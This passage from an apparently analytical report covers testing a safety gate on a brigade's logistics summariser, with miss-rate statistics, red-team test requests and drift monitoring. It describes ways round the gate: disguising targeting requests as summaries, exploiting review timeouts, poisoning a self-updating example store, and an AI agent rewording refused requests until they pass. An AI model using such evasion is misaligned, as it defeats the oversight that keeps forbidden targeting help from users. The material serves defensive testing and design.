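| Test result | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| No misses in 50 | 5.8% |
| No misses in 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 miss in 300 | 1.6% |
| 3 misses in 300 | 2.6% |
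| No misses in 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% miss rate may be too high for some uses. At 10 near-boundary requests a day, the gate would miss one every ten days on average. A headquarters that can tolerate only one miss a year needs a miss rate below about 0.03%, and would have to test about 11,000 requests without a miss to support that claim.

Testers need far fewer requests to reject a poor gate. A gate that catches only 25% of the requests it should catch has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching five out of five. Testers could expose it in an afternoon with twenty well-made requests, before anyone paid for the other 280.

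The formula assumes independent results, and 300 requests often provide fewer than 300 of them. Suppose a tester writes 30 requests and has a language model reword each one ten times. If all ten versions of a request always pass or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent results, and a test with no misses supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 9.5%.

A single total can also hide a high miss rate on one kind of forbidden work. If the 300 requests cover six kinds, with 50 requests each, the limit for any one kind is 5.8%. The test sets no limit for kinds it leaves out, so a gate that misses no targeting questions might still pass every request for the names of wounded soldiers.

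The acceptance rate at the chosen threshold is an estimate too. A designer who sets the threshold at the 950th of 1,000 held-out scores can expect the gate to accept between about 93.5% and 96% of later permitted requests, even if nothing else changes. At 990 permitted requests a day, that is roughly 38 to 64 false refusals.

### Who should write the test requests

The designer should not write the boundary requests, because the detector already reflects the designer's idea of what is forbidden. A model such as GPT-4o can produce thousands of requests, but they tend to share a style that a detector may learn to recognise. The brigade has three better sources.

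Staff officers know what people ask for. An officer who has worked a night shift in the logistics cell can list the questions that come up when a convoy is late, including some that stray into operations without anyone noticing. These are probably the most common requests near the mission boundary, and an outsider would struggle to invent them.

Operations officers and legal advisers know which requests the rules allow, so they can write the matched pairs that a probe needs for training. At least two of them should label each request independently. If they disagree, the rule needs rewriting before anyone can count the gate's decision on that request as an error.

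A team trying to beat the gate should write the rest of the test requests. The Department of Defense directive requires weapons to function against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, and someone with a stolen login would disguise a request for targets as a summary. The team's requests need a separate miss rate because they are deliberately difficult and don't show how often an ordinary officer's mistake gets through.

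Once the designer has read the requests that the gate missed and adjusted it to catch them, the same 300 test requests no longer support the 1% limit. Each round of repairs needs new requests, preferably from different writers, and the brigade should plan for several rounds.

That kind of testing may not fit the way the Pentagon usually buys equipment. In a separate review, GAO compared the department's test policies with four leading practices, which include involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting feedback from users throughout. The policies for buying software and for urgent needs contained some elements of these practices, but those for major programmes largely did not.

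### What happens when the gate fires

The simplest response is to block. It takes no staff time, but the full cost of every false refusal falls on the user. Let *C<sub>m</sub>* be the cost of letting a forbidden request through and *C<sub>r</sub>* the cost of refusing a permitted one. On the day described earlier, blocking prevents 2.5 misses at the price of 49.5 false refusals, so it is worthwhile only if

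2.5 *C<sub>m</sub>* > 49.5 *C<sub>r</sub>*, or *C<sub>m</sub>* > 19.8 *C<sub>r</sub>*

A miss must therefore do about twenty times as much harm as a false refusal. That ratio is plausible on a quiet day, when a refused officer spends twenty minutes adding up fuel figures by hand, but less plausible when a unit is running out of ammunition under fire and the refused summary would have shown which depot still had some.

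The same trade-off applies to weapons. Under the Department of Defense directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth puts even more weight on speed, arguing in a speech reported by WSKG that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the impact of "imperfect alignment". He was talking about the pace of military AI development, but a commander could apply the same reasoning to a gate that delays urgent work.

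A false refusal does less harm if a person reviews the request. If each review takes three minutes, the 52 daily alarms need about two and a half hours of a reviewer's time. This average is misleading because requests arrive in bursts. Suppose an attack brings 200 requests in one hour. At the usual rates, about 10 raise an alarm, and one reviewer can clear them in half an hour. But reports written under attack are often incomplete or oddly formatted. If that raised the false refusal rate to 20%, each hour of the attack would bring about 40 alarms. One reviewer would need two hours to clear them, so the queue would grow during the attack, when delays are most harmful.

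The brigade must decide in advance what happens to escalated requests still waiting for review after, say, five minutes. If the gate passes them automatically, anyone can defeat it by waiting for a busy period. If it refuses them automatically, escalating a request during an emergency amounts to blocking it. Either may be acceptable for a particular system, but a commander should make that choice in writing, not leave it to a software default.

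There may also be no person to ask. A revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the document, also quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer on plans for a network of AI agents to help commanders. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even so, another program in such a network could send requests to the brigade's model. After a refusal, that program might reword the request until it passed, or continue without the missing summary. The gate would have to send its alarms to a named person, whether a person or a program sent the request.

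Reduced function is often the best compromise for this task. When the gate fires, the system could fill in a fixed form that lists only the fuel and ammunition held by each friendly unit. This would give an officer who wanted a summary in the ally's format most of what he needed, but would give no targeting information to someone who asked which enemy convoy to strike. False refusals do much less harm this way, so the brigade can set a lower threshold that catches more near-boundary requests. But ordinary code has to produce the form, because a language model that can add free text to it could include the forbidden answer.

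Whenever the gate acts, a message should tell the user whether the request was blocked, sent to a reviewer or answered in reduced form, and whom to call in an emergency. If an officer can override the gate, the system should record who did so and why. Those records are also the easiest source of labelled requests for the next version.

### When units, language or mission change

A gate fitted in January measures how closely requests resemble January's. In *Out of Distribution Detection*, Eric Heim and Cole Frank of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute imagine a surveillance system trained to identify vehicles in the desert. When it moves to snowy mountains, it begins to mistake civilian vehicles for military targets. A detector that flags unfamiliar images would help there because the unfamiliar surroundings cause the errors. The brigade faces the same risk when its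 reports change. But unfamiliar reports may still be permitted, so an alarm should lead to a check and a refit of the gate rather than a permanent block.

Different changes call for different work.

| Change | What the brigade can keep | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new unit with its own report format | The rules and the forbidden examples | Add permitted examples, reset the threshold |
| A new language | The rules | Collect both kinds of example, test each language separately |
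| A new mission | The stored requests | Rewrite the rules, relabel every example, write new boundary tests |
| An updated or compressed model | The examples and their labels | Recompute the embeddings, refit, reset the threshold, repeat all tests |

A new mission is the easiest of these to overlook, because the requests may look the same as before. If the brigade takes over planning strikes on enemy supply lines, the convoy question may become permitted. The officer who changes the mission order therefore has to tell whoever maintains the gate.

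The daily number of alarms can reveal some of the other changes. The *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection Tutorial* for DataEval, a software library, recommends out-of-distribution detection for noticing drift in the images a deployed system receives. The headquarters could do the same with text. It expects 52 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 7 if requests are independent, so most days should bring between 38 and 66. Suppose an allied battalion begins to send 50 of the 990 permitted requests, and the gate refuses half of them. The expected total rises to about 75, which is enough to notice within a day or two.

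An increase in forbidden requests would be much harder to notice. If near-boundary requests doubled from 10 to 20 a day, the expected number of alarms would rise only from 52 to 54, well within normal variation, while misses would double from 7.5 to 15. The headquarters can find these misses only if somebody reads a random sample of the requests that passed. If 0.8% of passed requests are misses, a reader would have to check about 125 on average to find one.

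Reading passed requests matters even more if the gate updates itself, because only requests that a person has checked should be added to the stored examples. Adding every passed request could help the gate keep up with new formats, but in 30 days it would add about 28,000 requests, including 225 forbidden ones that the gate had missed. With a nearest-neighbour detector and *k* = 5, five similar targeting questions in the store are enough to make the next one look ordinary.

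The Department of Defense directive sets a comparable standard for weapons. Changes made after the first operational tests need further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those approved. A brigade could adopt a smaller version of this rule by naming in advance the changes that suspend the gate's approval and the fallback that applies until new tests are complete. For example, a reviewer might read all of a new allied unit's requests for the first week.

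Refitting the gate takes staff, and the office that manages education on the Pentagon's AI guidelines has few. In 2023 the department authorised it to hire ten people, but WSKG reports that only three of the posts were filled by February 2026 and that GAO thought the rest were unlikely to be filled. If every refit depends on a central office, the gate could stay out of date for a long time.

### Limits that do not depend on recognising the request

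Some limits work however a user words a request. The brigade can keep the summariser disconnected from maps, messaging and weapons, let it read only the logistics database, and allow only certain staff to use it. A conventional program can enforce each limit with an exact rule, so the brigade doesn't have to set a threshold or rely on a score that may be wrong.

Removing information before the model reads it is particularly effective. The convoy question has a useful answer only if the reports mention enemy convoys. If enemy positions are in a separate database field, the system can delete that field, and no rewording of the question can recover it. Free text is harder to filter, because a program must first recognise the sentences that mention the enemy. Suppose the program removes the positions from 95% of the reports that contain them. If the gate's 7.5 daily misses are spread evenly across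 those reports, fewer than 0.4 a day would involve a report that still contains a position. Even an imperfect data filter would therefore prevent far more forbidden answers than the gate does.

Withholding tools limits the damage when the gate misses an out-of-scope request. A model with no link to other systems can only produce text. That text may still mislead, as Gallego's question about targeting recommendations implies, but a person has to act on it before anything happens. If the same model can place orders or send target coordinates, a single miss may have effects before anyone notices.

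Weapon makers already restrict systems in this way. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission on their own. An operator still has to approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Because this applies to every attack, the safeguard does not depend on the drone's ability to identify improper ones.

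How firmly such a limit holds depends on whether it is set by policy or built into the machine. Just Security also notes that some weapons that could operate autonomously are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. A commander or a new policy can lift such a restriction without changing the machine. A limit that comes from a missing network connection is harder to lift quickly, because restoring the connection takes time and an engineer.

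Permission limits also have drawbacks. A useful logistics summary may need to mention that enemy fire destroyed two trucks on the northern road, but a filter that removed every reference to the enemy would delete that sentence. If the sentence stays in, someone can ask what it implies about the enemy's position, and neither the database rules nor the missing tools prevent the system from answering. Access rules leave a similar gap, since an authorized officer can still ask the system for something outside its job.

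The brigade should therefore first remove the data, connections and users that the task does not need, then list the harmful requests that remain possible. For the summariser, the list might be short enough for a reviewer or a judge model to handle. If the list still includes requests that could get someone killed, a gate that catches a quarter of them does not justify deploying the system.
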